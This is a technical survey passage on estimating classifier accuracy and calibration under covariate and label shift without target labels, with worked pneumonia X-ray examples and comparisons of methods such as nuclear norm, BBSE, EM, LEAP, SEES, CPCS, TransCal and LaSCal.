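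The ensemble also estimated the F1 score, a metric that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, more accurately than the best existing method. The error fell from 20.6 to 14.8 points in classification, from 7.1 to 3.4 in segmentation of two-dimensional heart slices, and from 16.1 to 7.7 in three-dimensional segmentation of prostates and brain lesions. The ensemble made almost no difference to estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases found, on heart slices, where the errors were 3.07 and 3.09. Li and colleagues report that about 60 labelled validation images per class were enough for stable estimates in classification.

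They recommend treating strong disagreement between the scores as a warning that the shift may be severe. This seems sensible, but agreement between them offers little reassurance. In the two-class example of portable X-ray machines, confidence, entropy, the margin and Doctor are each constant over all images, so none would change if the classifier moved to a hospital where it was right only 65% of the time.

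### Scores of the whole prediction matrix

All the scores so far treat each input separately. Another approach is to stack the softmax vectors for n inputs and K classes into an n × K prediction matrix and compute one number from the whole matrix. This number can reflect how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes, a property called dispersity.

*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) measured dispersity by the entropy of the predicted class proportions. For four networks tested on corrupted ImageNet images, the rank correlation between this entropy and accuracy was above 0.95. Deng, Suh and colleagues, who wrote the paper, suggest that a shift often makes the internal features of many inputs cluster together, so the classifier assigns too many inputs to a few classes.

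Dispersity doesn't depend on how certain the individual predictions are. Two scores combine it with certainty.

Mutual information is the entropy of the average softmax vector minus the average entropy of the individual vectors. It is high when individual predictions are certain but differ between inputs. On bird photographs, its average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.995, compared with 0.885 for mean negative entropy.

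The nuclear norm is the sum of the prediction matrix's singular values. These measure how much of the matrix lies along each of several independent directions, so if all the rows are the same, only one singular value is above zero. Dividing the sum by √(min(n, K) · n), its largest possible value, makes the score depend less on the size of the dataset. The table gives an example with four inputs and two classes.

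| Predictions | Mean confidence | Normalised nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two certainly class 1, two certainly class 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three certainly class 1, one certainly class 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| All four certainly class 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| All four undecided between the classes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When every prediction is certain, the singular values are the square roots of the number of predictions in each class. A three-to-one split therefore barely lowers the score, but putting every input in one class lowers it considerably. Like COT, the nuclear norm is unaffected by errors that leave the class counts unchanged, such as swapping the two classes.

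#### MaNo and average energy

In their 2025 extension, Deng and colleagues included two scores computed from logits. MaNo, short for matrix norm, first turns each input's logits into values that sum to 1. If the softmax outputs are far from uniform on average, it uses the exponential, as softmax does. Otherwise it replaces exp(z) with the approximation 1 + z + z²/2, which grows much more slowly. For logits of 10 and 0, for example, softmax gives the first class 0.99995, while the approximation gives it 0.98. MaNo then combines all the resulting values qᵢₖ into one score:

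MaNo = [ (1 / nK) Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ⁴ ]^(1/4)

The fourth power gives the largest values most of the weight, so MaNo mainly measures confidence.

Average energy is the mean energy score over the dataset. Deng and colleagues put a minus sign in front of it, so in their version a higher value generally means less confidence.

The table gives the average R² between each score and accuracy, for fixed models tested on many target sets. The 3D shifts are simulated effects, such as fog and blur, that depend on the depth of the scene.

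| Score | CIFAR-10 | Bird photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet, 3D shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Mean energy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| MaNo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Entropy of the average softmax vector | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(The 0.85 is the average of the results for the five networks. The published average is 0.90, which doesn't match them.)

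The nuclear norm was the most consistent score. Its advantage was small on the 3D shifts, where mean confidence already did well. ATC did slightly better there, with 0.985 compared with 0.975 for the nuclear norm. MaNo helped on bird photographs but did worse than mean confidence on both ImageNet benchmarks.

Mean energy was the least dependable score. On the 3D shifts, its R² was 0.81 for a DenseNet and only 0.08 for a Vision Transformer. It also ranked different models poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.416, compared with 0.883 for the nuclear norm. This is unsurprising, because two networks can give identical probabilities with very different logits, so their energies aren't comparable.

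Results for the same network can also vary between studies. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, mean confidence had an R² of 0.89 in the 2023 paper and 0.54 in the 2025 one, perhaps because the trained weights differed. The nuclear norm had an R² of 0.97 in both papers.

#### From correlation to a percentage

A score can have a high R² without being an accuracy estimate. For example, if a classifier confidently assigns every input to one class, its nuclear norm is 0.71 with two classes but 0.03 with 1,000, provided there are at least as many inputs as classes. In either case, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Converting the score into a percentage requires a regression on labelled shifted datasets, as in the regression form of DoC.

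The same is true of mean entropy, mean energy, mutual information, MaNo and the measures of dispersity. AC, DoC, ATC and COT give a percentage directly, so they are the only options for someone who has no labelled shifted data and can't create any. Deng and colleagues fitted lines on corrupted ImageNet images and found that six real-world test sets lay close to the line for the nuclear norm. For the other scores in the 2023 comparison, the test sets of sketches and of unusual views of everyday objects lay far from the lines.

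The nuclear norm also needs reasonably balanced classes. If there are two classes and 90% of the inputs belong to one of them, a perfect and completely certain classifier scores only 0.89. In the tests on unbalanced ImageNet-C images, the nuclear norm and mutual information became less reliable at the same level of imbalance as COT did.

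## When class proportions change

Class proportions often change when a classifier is used somewhere new. Pneumonia, for example, was nearly 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai X-rays as in those from the NIH. Such a change can make AC and DoC badly wrong, even if the classifier is fully calibrated on the source and still recognises each class as well as before. But if only the class proportions have changed, one can correct the estimate without target labels.

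### Confidence can rise while accuracy falls

The earlier model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray looks cloudy detects 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 70% of healthy ones (its specificity). Suppose it is fully calibrated on the source, where half the patients are ill, so its confidence in each diagnosis equals the accuracy of that diagnosis there. At the target hospital, label shift has reduced the share of sick patients to 10%.

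| | Confidence | Share of source | Accuracy on source | Share of target | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, diagnosed as pneumonia | 0.75 | 60% | 75% | 36% | 25% |
| Clear, diagnosed as healthy | 0.875 | 40% | 87.5% | 64% | 98.4% |
| All images | | 100% | 80% | 100% | 72% |

AC on the target is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%. DoC is also 83%, because there is no gap on the source to correct. Both estimates rise by 3 points because more of the images are clear, and the model is more confident about clear images. Accuracy, however, falls by 8 points because most cloudy images now come from healthy patients.

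ATC does even worse. If a third of the cloudy images are counted as errors to break the ties, ATC estimates accuracy at 80% on the source and 88% on the target. COT's target estimate of 72.5% is close to the true accuracy, but only by luck. COT assumes that half the patients are ill, as in the source, so it counts the shortage of pneumonia diagnoses as missed cases, when nearly all the real errors are false alarms.

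If a share q of the target patients is ill, accuracy is 0.7 + 0.2q and AC is 0.8375 − 0.075q, so accuracy rises and AC falls as q increases. With 90% of patients ill, accuracy would be 88% and AC 77%, so a change in class proportions can also make AC too low.

The formula for accuracy also shows that accuracy stays between 70% and 90% however common the disease is, so the worst case is 70%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states the general rule that, under label shift, accuracy can't fall below the lowest recall of any class, where recall is the share of a class that the classifier recognises. This bound requires no estimate of the new proportions.

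### Correcting the estimate

The correction has three steps:

1. Estimate the new proportion of sick patients. Under label shift, 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy still have cloudy images, so 0.36 = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), which gives q = 0.1.
2. Adjust the probabilities. Multiply the probability of each class by its importance weight, the ratio of its new proportion to its old one, and rescale the results to sum to 1. The weights are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for health. For a cloudy image, 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45, so the adjusted probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. For a clear image, they are 0.016 and 0.984.
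3. Average the adjusted probability of the class that the model originally predicted. This gives 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.984 = 0.72, which is the true accuracy.

Averaging the largest adjusted probability in step 3 would be a mistake, because the result, 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.984 = 0.90, is the accuracy of a different classifier. After the adjustment, health is the more probable class even for cloudy images, so a classifier that used the adjusted probabilities would call every patient healthy and be correct for about 90% of them. The hospital wants to know the accuracy of its existing model, which still diagnoses pneumonia from every cloudy image.

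A shorter way to estimate accuracy alone is to weight the recall of each class by its new proportion, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. This does not require the probabilities, so it works even for a badly calibrated model. The adjusted probabilities are still useful for identifying which predictions are likely to be wrong.

The regression form of DoC can also make the correction. Under label shift, labelled shifted data can be created by resampling the source in different class proportions. Moreo fitted the regression to 100 such samples of 250 inputs each. For the X-ray model, the fitted slope would be −2.67, because accuracy falls by 2.67 points for each point that mean confidence rises. Mean confidence rose by 3 points, so the estimated accuracy is 80 − 8 = 72%. The regression is less reliable with more than two classes, because very different mixes of classes can have the same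 mean confidence.

All these corrections depend on the label shift assumption as well as the new proportions. Without that assumption, if 10% of patients are ill and 36% of images are cloudy, accuracy could be anywhere from 54% (if no ill patient has a cloudy image) to 74% (if every ill patient does).

### Estimating the new proportions

Quantification is the task of estimating class proportions from unlabelled data. The simplest method is to count the predictions in each class, but here that would give 36% sick patients instead of 10%.

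#### Inverting the confusion matrix

Step 1 above corrects the count with the model's known error rates. If c is the share of positive predictions on the target, the solution is

q = (c − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity, here 0.3. With more classes, there is one such equation per class. Solving them together means inverting the matrix that gives the share of each predicted class for each true class. Quantification researchers call this method adjusted classify and count, according to Moreo. Lipton and colleagues rediscovered it in 2018 and made it popular in machine learning as black-box shift estimation (BBSE).

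BBSE uses only the predicted classes, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it does need accurate error rates. With 500 target images, the share of cloudy ones has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. This produces a standard deviation of 3.6 points in q but only 0.7 points in the accuracy estimate. Errors in the source measurements affect the accuracy estimate more. A specificity measured on 250 healthy patients has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and an error of that size moves the accuracy estimate by about 3.5 points.

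The equation can also give impossible answers. If only 28% of the target images were classified as cloudy, q would be −3%. When the sensitivity is close to the false positive rate, the equation divides by a number near zero, so the estimate becomes very unstable. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reports tests in which extreme cases accounted for most of the difference in average error between this method and better ones.

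#### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues proposed an expectation-maximisation (EM) method in 2002 that uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from the source proportions and repeats two steps:

1. Adjust every target probability to the current estimate of the proportions, as in step 2 of the correction.
2. Take the mean of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate.

For the X-ray model, the estimated share of sick patients starts at 50%. The mean probability of pneumonia on the target is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.35, so the next estimate is 35%. Further rounds give 27%, 22% and 19%, and the estimates converge to the correct 10%.

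But EM depends on calibration. If the model made the same predictions with confidence 0.95 for cloudy images and 0.98 for clear ones, EM would converge to 33% sick patients, and the corrected accuracy estimate would be 96%. BBSE would still give 10% and 72%, because the predictions are the same.

The remedy is to recalibrate on labelled source data first, as Alexandari and colleagues did in 2020. Temperature scaling alone may not be enough. In the example, no single temperature turns 0.95 into 0.75 and also 0.98 into 0.875. Combining a temperature with a constant added to one class's logit does both, and Alexandari and colleagues recommend this kind of "bias-corrected" calibration.

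If the probabilities are right, EM can be more precise than BBSE because it distinguishes confident predictions from doubtful ones. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) compared EM with adjusted classify and count, the two-class form of BBSE, on simulated data. When one class made up 1% of the target, adjusted classify and count was off by 110% of the true proportion and EM by 30%. When that class made up 10%, the errors were 5% and 3%, respectively.

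Even an error of 110% may matter little for accuracy. If 1% of patients in the X-ray model's target were sick and the estimate was 2%, the accuracy estimate would change by only 0.2 points. But the estimated precision, the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct, would double from 2.9% to 5.8%.

EM does not reliably give good accuracy estimates either. Moreo built an estimator that runs EM separately on the predicted positives and negatives. Under label shift, it did worse than assuming that accuracy stays the same as on the source data.

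### LEAP and its successors

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2024), in *LEAP for CAP*, estimate the whole confusion matrix, from which one can compute accuracy and many other metrics. LEAP is short for Linear Equation-based Accuracy Prediction. With K classes, the matrix has K² unknown entries, and label shift provides enough linear equations to solve for them. For the X-ray model, the four equations are:

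- The four entries sum to 1.
- The entries for cloudy images sum to 0.36.
- The model detects 90% of sick patients, as on the source.
- The entries for sick patients sum to q, which is 0.1.

The solution is:

| | Diagnosed as pneumonia | Diagnosed as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9% | 1% |
| Healthy | 27% | 63% |

Accuracy is 9% + 63% = 72%, as before. The F1 score for pneumonia is 2 × 0.09 / (2 × 0.09 + 0.27 + 0.01) = 0.39, down from 0.82 on the source. So the fall in accuracy from 80% to 72% greatly understates how much less useful the model's pneumonia diagnoses have become.

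If the equations have no valid solution, for instance because an entry would be negative, LEAP uses the valid matrix that comes closest to satisfying them. One can also estimate q with a different method, as Volpi and colleagues did with KDEy, which uses the probabilities rather than only the predicted classes. It finds the mixture of source classes whose distribution of probabilities best matches the target's.

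The tests of LEAP used 1,000 sets of 100 inputs from each dataset. Each set's class proportions were random, with every possible mix equally likely. LEAP with KDEy reportedly tended to estimate accuracy better than earlier methods. The target sets were resampled class by class from the same data, which guaranteed label shift. The results therefore show how well LEAP works when its assumption of label shift is true, and they cover far more extreme proportions than most users will meet.

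The follow-up paper, *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025), notes that the matrix must satisfy more than K² equations, so one can choose which to use. Two new variants, S-LEAP and O-LEAP, did systematically better than the original. The comparison also included COT and CBPE, after both were adapted to label shift. COT needed estimated target proportions instead of source proportions, and CBPE needed probabilities calibrated on the target.

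*Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) uses O-LEAP to choose between classifiers by estimating each one's accuracy on the unlabelled data at hand. The most accurate classifier can change when class proportions change. For example, a model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity would match the X-ray model's 80% accuracy on the source, but at the target hospital it would be 88% accurate, compared with 72% for the X-ray model.

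A single accuracy estimate doesn't show how far to trust such a comparison. In *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026) therefore propose three algorithms, one of them Bayesian, that also return a measure of uncertainty. One of the three often gave the best balance between accurate estimates and good intervals.

### Class-specific calibration

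Another approach keeps AC, DoC and ATC but fits a separate correction for each predicted class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, introduced it to correct the opposite confidence errors that models trained on unbalanced data make on common and rare classes. The three estimators change as follows:

- Temperature scaling uses one temperature per class, chosen so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the source among predictions of that class.
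- DoC subtracts a separate gap between mean confidence and accuracy for each predicted class.
- ATC uses one threshold per class, chosen so that the share of predictions above it equals the source accuracy of predictions of that class.

None of this changes the predictions, because the correction depends on the class already predicted.

The later MOVAL study by Li and colleagues gives the most complete results. The table shows the MAE in points, averaged over the two unbalanced CIFAR tasks and the skin lesions.

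| Estimator | One correction for all classes | One correction per predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score after temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The gain was larger for metrics that depend on individual classes. Averaged over the estimators, the error fell from 21.25 to 13.95 points for F1 and from 20.40 to 14.96 points for sensitivity. This makes sense because errors that cancel between classes still distort each class's metrics. An F1 estimate that is off by 14 points is still too rough for most decisions, and the error for precision was 26.99 points even with class-specific corrections.

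In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues also ran tests on six collections of skin images from other institutions, where the class proportions actually differ. Moles made up 67% of the source images, but 99% of one collection and 34% of another. Class-specific thresholds lowered ATC's error on these collections from 7.1 to 5.8 points, an 18% improvement that was not statistically significant. The clearest gains were in segmentation, where background makes up most of each scan. On prostate scans from other institutions, the error in estimating the overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 16.7 to 4.3 points.

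#### Is it robust to label shift?

Class-specific calibration can overestimate accuracy when class proportions change, although Li and colleagues describe it in the MOVAL paper as robust to label shift because it tracks performance separately for each class. On the source, the X-ray model's confidence already equals its accuracy for each predicted class (0.75 for pneumonia and 0.875 for health). The class-specific temperatures are therefore 1 and the gaps are 0, so the estimate on the target is still 83%. Class-specific ATC, with ties broken separately within each class, also gives 83%, but the true accuracy is 72%.

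This happens because these corrections group inputs by predicted class. Label shift changes the model's accuracy within each predicted class, even though its accuracy within each true class stays at 90% for the sick and 70% for the healthy. Here the accuracy of pneumonia diagnoses falls from 75% to 25%. Class-specific calibration would be right if accuracy within each predicted class stayed the same, as it does if covariate shift is the reason 36% of the images are cloudy.

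An experiment in the MOVAL study fits this explanation. Li and colleagues kept only the two rarest classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-10 task in the target. Class-specific calibration reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still large. Any prediction of one of the other eight classes is wrong in this target, but the estimate still assigns it the accuracy that such predictions had on the source.

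The MOVAL paper's discussion makes a weaker claim that is closer to the evidence. It says that MOVAL is "not highly sensitive" to changes in class proportions but generally works best when the proportions match. If the proportions are known to have changed, BBSE or EM addresses the problem directly. Class-specific calibration on the source data can at most make EM's probabilities more reliable.

### When inputs within a class change too

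Corrections for label shift can make an estimate worse if the inputs within a class have changed. Suppose half the patients at a new hospital are ill, as in the source data, but its older machines make 45% of healthy patients' images cloudy instead of 30%. Accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 72.5%.

The share of cloudy images rises to 67.5%. BBSE attributes the whole rise to a larger share of sick patients and estimates q = (0.675 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 62.5%. The corrected accuracy estimate is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 82.5%, which is 10 points too high. Uncorrected AC is 79.1%, only 6.6 points too high.

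We can sometimes tell from the data that label shift isn't the whole explanation. If 95% of the images were cloudy, no mix of sick and healthy patients could produce them, since at most 90% of either group has cloudy images. At 67.5%, the equation has a plausible solution. The check is stricter for a model with many levels of confidence, because the whole distribution of confidence must match some mixture of the source classes, though a good match still does not prove label shift.

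The choice of assumption therefore has to come mostly from knowledge of the problem. Volpi and colleagues suggest asking whether the labels cause the inputs or the other way round. A disease causes its symptoms, so label shift is a reasonable assumption during an epidemic. If a model predicts heart disease from age, smoking and cholesterol, the inputs are possible causes, so covariate shift is the more natural assumption. An X-ray image depends on the machine as well as the disease, so a change of hospital can easily violate the label shift assumption.

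Moreo tested LEAP under both label shift and covariate shift. To simulate covariate shift, he trained language models to classify reviews from one website as positive or negative, then gradually mixed in reviews from another. LEAP did best under label shift, but under covariate shift it was no better than assuming that accuracy stays the same as on the source data.

#### Joint shifts of labels and a few features

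In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) relax the label shift assumption. Under their assumption, sparse joint shift, the labels and a few features may change together, but the distribution of the other features, given those features and the label, stays the same. For example, a company might lose more customers than before in some states and fewer in others, while both the customers who leave and those who stay behave as they used to in each state. There is then label shift within each state. If no features shift jointly with the labels, sparse joint shift is ordinary label shift.

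The SEES method uses importance weights that depend only on the label and a few features. It chooses the weights so that the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs, then applies them to the model's errors on the source. It also reports which features changed. SEES-c handles continuous features, and SEES-d handles discrete ones.

Unlabelled data determine the answer only if the remaining features distinguish the possible combinations of label and shifted features well enough that no two explanations of the shift produce the same distribution of target inputs. Chen and colleagues show that this condition can fail when more than half of the features may shift.

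They illustrate the method with a model that predicts COVID-19 test results. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target data, they raised this to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. The true difference in accuracy was 15.5 points. SEES-d estimated 16.7 points and identified age as the feature that had changed. BBSE estimated 26.3 points because it applied one change in proportions to both age groups. KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, estimated only 1.6 points. They built this shift to fit the assumption behind SEES, so SEES was expected to do well.

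Chen and colleagues also tested real shifts. For two datasets, on employment and income, they trained a model on one American state and estimated its accuracy in another. For the third, on insurance, they used different years instead of different states. The table shows the root mean square error, in points, which gives large errors more weight than the MAE does.

| Dataset | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
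|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c did best on all three. SEES-d was slightly worse than BBSE on insurance, although Chen and colleagues write that SEES consistently outperformed it. Under pure label shift, both versions were slightly worse than BBSE, which estimates fewer quantities. The comparison did not include AC, DoC or ATC, so it doesn't show whether SEES would beat a confidence-based estimator on these data.

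SEES also needs features that are meaningful individually, such as age or state, unlike the pixels of an X-ray. A hospital could instead use recorded details such as the type of machine. If the source data included enough images from the older machines, the hospital could measure the model's error rates on those images and correct for label shift within each machine type. If the source data had no images from the older machines, the hospital could not learn from them that 45% of healthy patients now look ill.

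## Recalibrating without target labels

AC would be unbiased if we could calibrate the classifier on the target, but calibration normally requires labels. Several methods try to calibrate it using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Each needs an assumption about how the two are related.

### Weighting the source data

For covariate shift, the usual recipe has three steps:

1. Train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. This requires no class labels.
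2. Turn its output into importance weights. If it saw equally many source and target inputs and gives input x a probability g(x) of coming from the source, the weight is w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x).
3. Fit the calibration map on labelled source data, multiplying the loss on each example by its weight.

PAPE, a method for monitoring deployed models, uses the same approach. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives the underlying theorem, which states that with the true weights, the expected weighted loss on the source equals the expected loss on the target. This holds because the weights turn the source frequency of each input into its target frequency, and covariate shift leaves the label probabilities for that input unchanged.

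The earlier X-ray classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 95% of images from fixed machines and 65% of those from portable ones. The source has equal numbers of images from each type of machine, and the target has only images from portable machines.

| | Share of source | Share of target | g(x) | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 95% |
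| Portable | 50% | 100% | 1/3 | 2 | 65% |

The weighted accuracy on the source is (0.5 × 0 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.65. The calibration map therefore turns 0.8 into 0.65, and AC estimates the target accuracy exactly.

The weighted accuracy is already an estimate of target accuracy, but recalibrating and then computing AC has one advantage. It uses the target's own outputs to measure how often each confidence level occurs, so errors in the weights matter only if they distort the accuracy within a level.

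### When source and target barely overlap

Now suppose that portable machines took only 1% of the source images. The correct weight for a portable image is 1 / 0.01 = 100. Of 1,000 labelled source images, about ten are portable, and the rest have a weight of zero. The weighted accuracy is therefore just the accuracy on those ten images, which has a standard deviation of 15 points.

Large weights are also hard to estimate. A weight of 100 corresponds to g(x) of about 1%. If the discriminator instead outputs 0.1% for one of the ten images, that image's weight is about 1,000, more than half of the total weight. If six of the other nine predictions are correct, the accuracy estimate is 84% when the prediction on that image is right and 32% when it is wrong. Near g(x) = 50%, the same error of about 0.9 percentage points would change the weight by less than 4%.

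If the source contains no portable images, the recipe fails without warning. The discriminator still assigns weights to the fixed-machine images, but the weighted accuracy is about 95% whatever the weights are.

### CPCS

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed this recipe into a method that later papers call CPCS. It assumes covariate shift and that no weight exceeds some limit U. They prove that the calibration error on the target, measured by squared gaps, is at most the sum of two terms:

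- the weighted squared error of the probabilities on the source;
- (1 + U)⁴ times the amount by which the discriminator's squared error exceeds the lowest possible value.

CPCS trains the discriminator first, then chooses the temperature that minimises the weighted squared error. For U = 100, the factor (1 + U)⁴ is about 100 million, so the bound is useful only if the discriminator is almost perfect.

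The derivation also adds ½ to every estimated weight. In the X-ray example, the weights become 2.5 and 0.5 instead of 2 and 0. The best single confidence is then 0.70 instead of 0.65, so AC would be 5 points too high even with a perfect discriminator.

Park and colleagues also train extra layers whose features make source and target hard to tell apart, in order to keep the weights small. This step is a heuristic, because two kinds of image can have similar features and still differ in how often the classifier is right about them.

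They tested CPCS on digits and on photographs of office objects. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and the office photographs come from Amazon's website or a DSLR camera. The table gives the ECE on the target, averaged over ten runs.

| Source → target | Accuracy | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and new features |
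|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 52.6% | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 77.5% | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 65.9% | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 29.6% | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 30.0% | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

The weights helped a lot from USPS to MNIST, a shift that Park and colleagues believe is small. From MNIST to SVHN, the weights led to an ECE more than twice as large as with ordinary temperature scaling. Most of the handwritten digits had weights near zero in this second shift, so the temperature depended on a few images whose weights varied greatly from run to run. The new features lowered the average ECE to 8.6%, but with a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

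Temperature scaling nearly doubled the ECE on the shift from DSLR to Amazon. The validation set had only 74 images, and the fitted temperature must have raised the confidences. Weighting the same images changed almost nothing.

### TransCal

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, studied classifiers trained with domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target inputs during training to raise accuracy on the target. They found that adaptation raised the ECE as well as the accuracy. Their method, TransCal, also assumes covariate shift and bounded weights, but differs from CPCS in three ways:

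- It minimises a weighted ECE instead of a squared error, because squared error mixes calibration with accuracy.
- It raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10. With λ = 0, every example counts equally, as in ordinary recalibration.
- It corrects the ECE estimate for chance variation. The true weights average 1 over the source, so if they happen to average 1.2 in a sample, TransCal adjusts the estimate according to how strongly the two vary together. It makes a similar correction using accuracy on the source.

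TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together by minimising the estimated ECE. This is a questionable way to choose λ, because λ changes only how much each source example counts in the estimate, not the classifier's probabilities. The chosen λ may therefore give the lowest estimate of the calibration error rather than the most accurate one.

The results were nevertheless better than those of CPCS. The next table gives the average ECE on the target. CDAN and MDD are adaptation methods, and Office-Home is a dataset of images of everyday objects in four styles. The last column shows the lowest ECE that a single temperature can achieve when it is chosen using target labels.

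| Task | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Temperature fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, CDAN | 26.8% | 16.8% | 19.8% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Office-Home, MDD | 22.7% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 11.6% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet to sketches, MDD | 19.7% | 14.7% | 14.2% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Simulated to real images, MDD | 30.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Amazon reviews, new products | 16.7% | 9.2% | Not tested | 5.9% | 2.2% |

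TransCal closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between temperature scaling on the source and on the target. But when the source was book reviews and the target DVD reviews, the ECE was higher with TransCal (8.0%) than with ordinary temperature scaling (5.9%). CPCS had a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling on 10 of the 25 image tasks in the paper's main results, but its average ECE on Office-Home was higher with both CDAN and MDD.

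### LaSCal and label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends on the class instead of the input. In the example where pneumonia falls from 50% to 10% of patients, sick patients get a weight of 0.2 and healthy patients get 1.8. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) applied such weights to a simulated two-class problem where one class grew from 50% to 80% of the data. Recalibrating with estimated weights gave nearly perfect calibration, almost identical to the result with the true weights.

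*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) uses class weights to estimate the calibration error on the target without target labels. In the X-ray example, the weights lower the share of sick patients among those with cloudy images from 75% to 25%. The model still gives these images a 75% probability of pneumonia, so the estimated gap on the target is 50 percentage points. LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimises this estimated error. The method assumes label shift and that the target contains no new classes. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) states the second assumption explicitly for the same kind of estimator.

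Temperature scaling can't fully correct such a gap. In a two-class problem, it can't lower confidence in the predicted class below 0.5, but only 25% of the pneumonia diagnoses at the target hospital are right. Adjusting the probability of each class separately, as EM does, can lower a probability of 0.75 to 0.25.

Moreo's experiments are consistent with this limit. Moreo compared 16 calibration methods on ten two-class datasets with random class proportions, using a version of the ECE with squared gaps. With logistic regression, the average error (multiplied by 100) was 3.9 for ordinary recalibration on the source, 3.7 for CPCS, 3.3 for TransCal, 2.2 for LaSCal and 1.0 for EM after bias-corrected calibration. With naive Bayes, whose probabilities are much worse before recalibration, LaSCal did better than EM (2.5 versus about 6).

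Work on label shift has since turned to streaming data. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, train a separate, calibrated classifier only to estimate the current class proportions, so they don't rely on the main classifier's probabilities, which may be poor if its type of model doesn't suit the data.

### Preparing for shifts in advance

One can also recalibrate before seeing any target data. In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed adding increasing amounts of random noise to the labelled validation images and fitting the calibration map on the noisy copies. The copies keep their labels, so the map can account for how confidence and accuracy diverge as image quality drops.

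A single temperature fitted this way is a compromise. If clean images need a temperature of 1.2 and very noisy ones need 2.5, a value in between makes the classifier underconfident on the clean images and overconfident on the noisy ones. Roschewitz and colleagues observed that improving calibration under shift can worsen it on the source, and this compromise is one way that can happen.

Multi-domain temperature scaling, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids the compromise but requires labelled data from several domains, such as several hospitals. It fits a temperature for each domain, then fits a regression that predicts the temperature from the network's internal features, so each new input gets its own temperature. If the features differ between fixed and portable X-rays, the method could lower confidence on portable images and raise it on fixed ones, which no single map from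 confidence to confidence can do.

Both approaches assume that the real shift resembles the shifts used for fitting. Guillory and colleagues' regression for DoC relied on a similar assumption, which failed on ImageNet-A.

### Three equivalent problems

Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect solution to any one of three problems would also solve the other two. The problems are calibration, estimating class proportions and predicting accuracy, each on an arbitrary unlabelled set. The proofs are constructive:

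- **From calibration to class proportions.** Average the calibrated probabilities of the positive class.
- **From calibration to accuracy.** Split the inputs by predicted class and calibrate each part separately. Add the probabilities of the positive class among predicted positives to those of the negative class among predicted negatives, and divide by the number of inputs.
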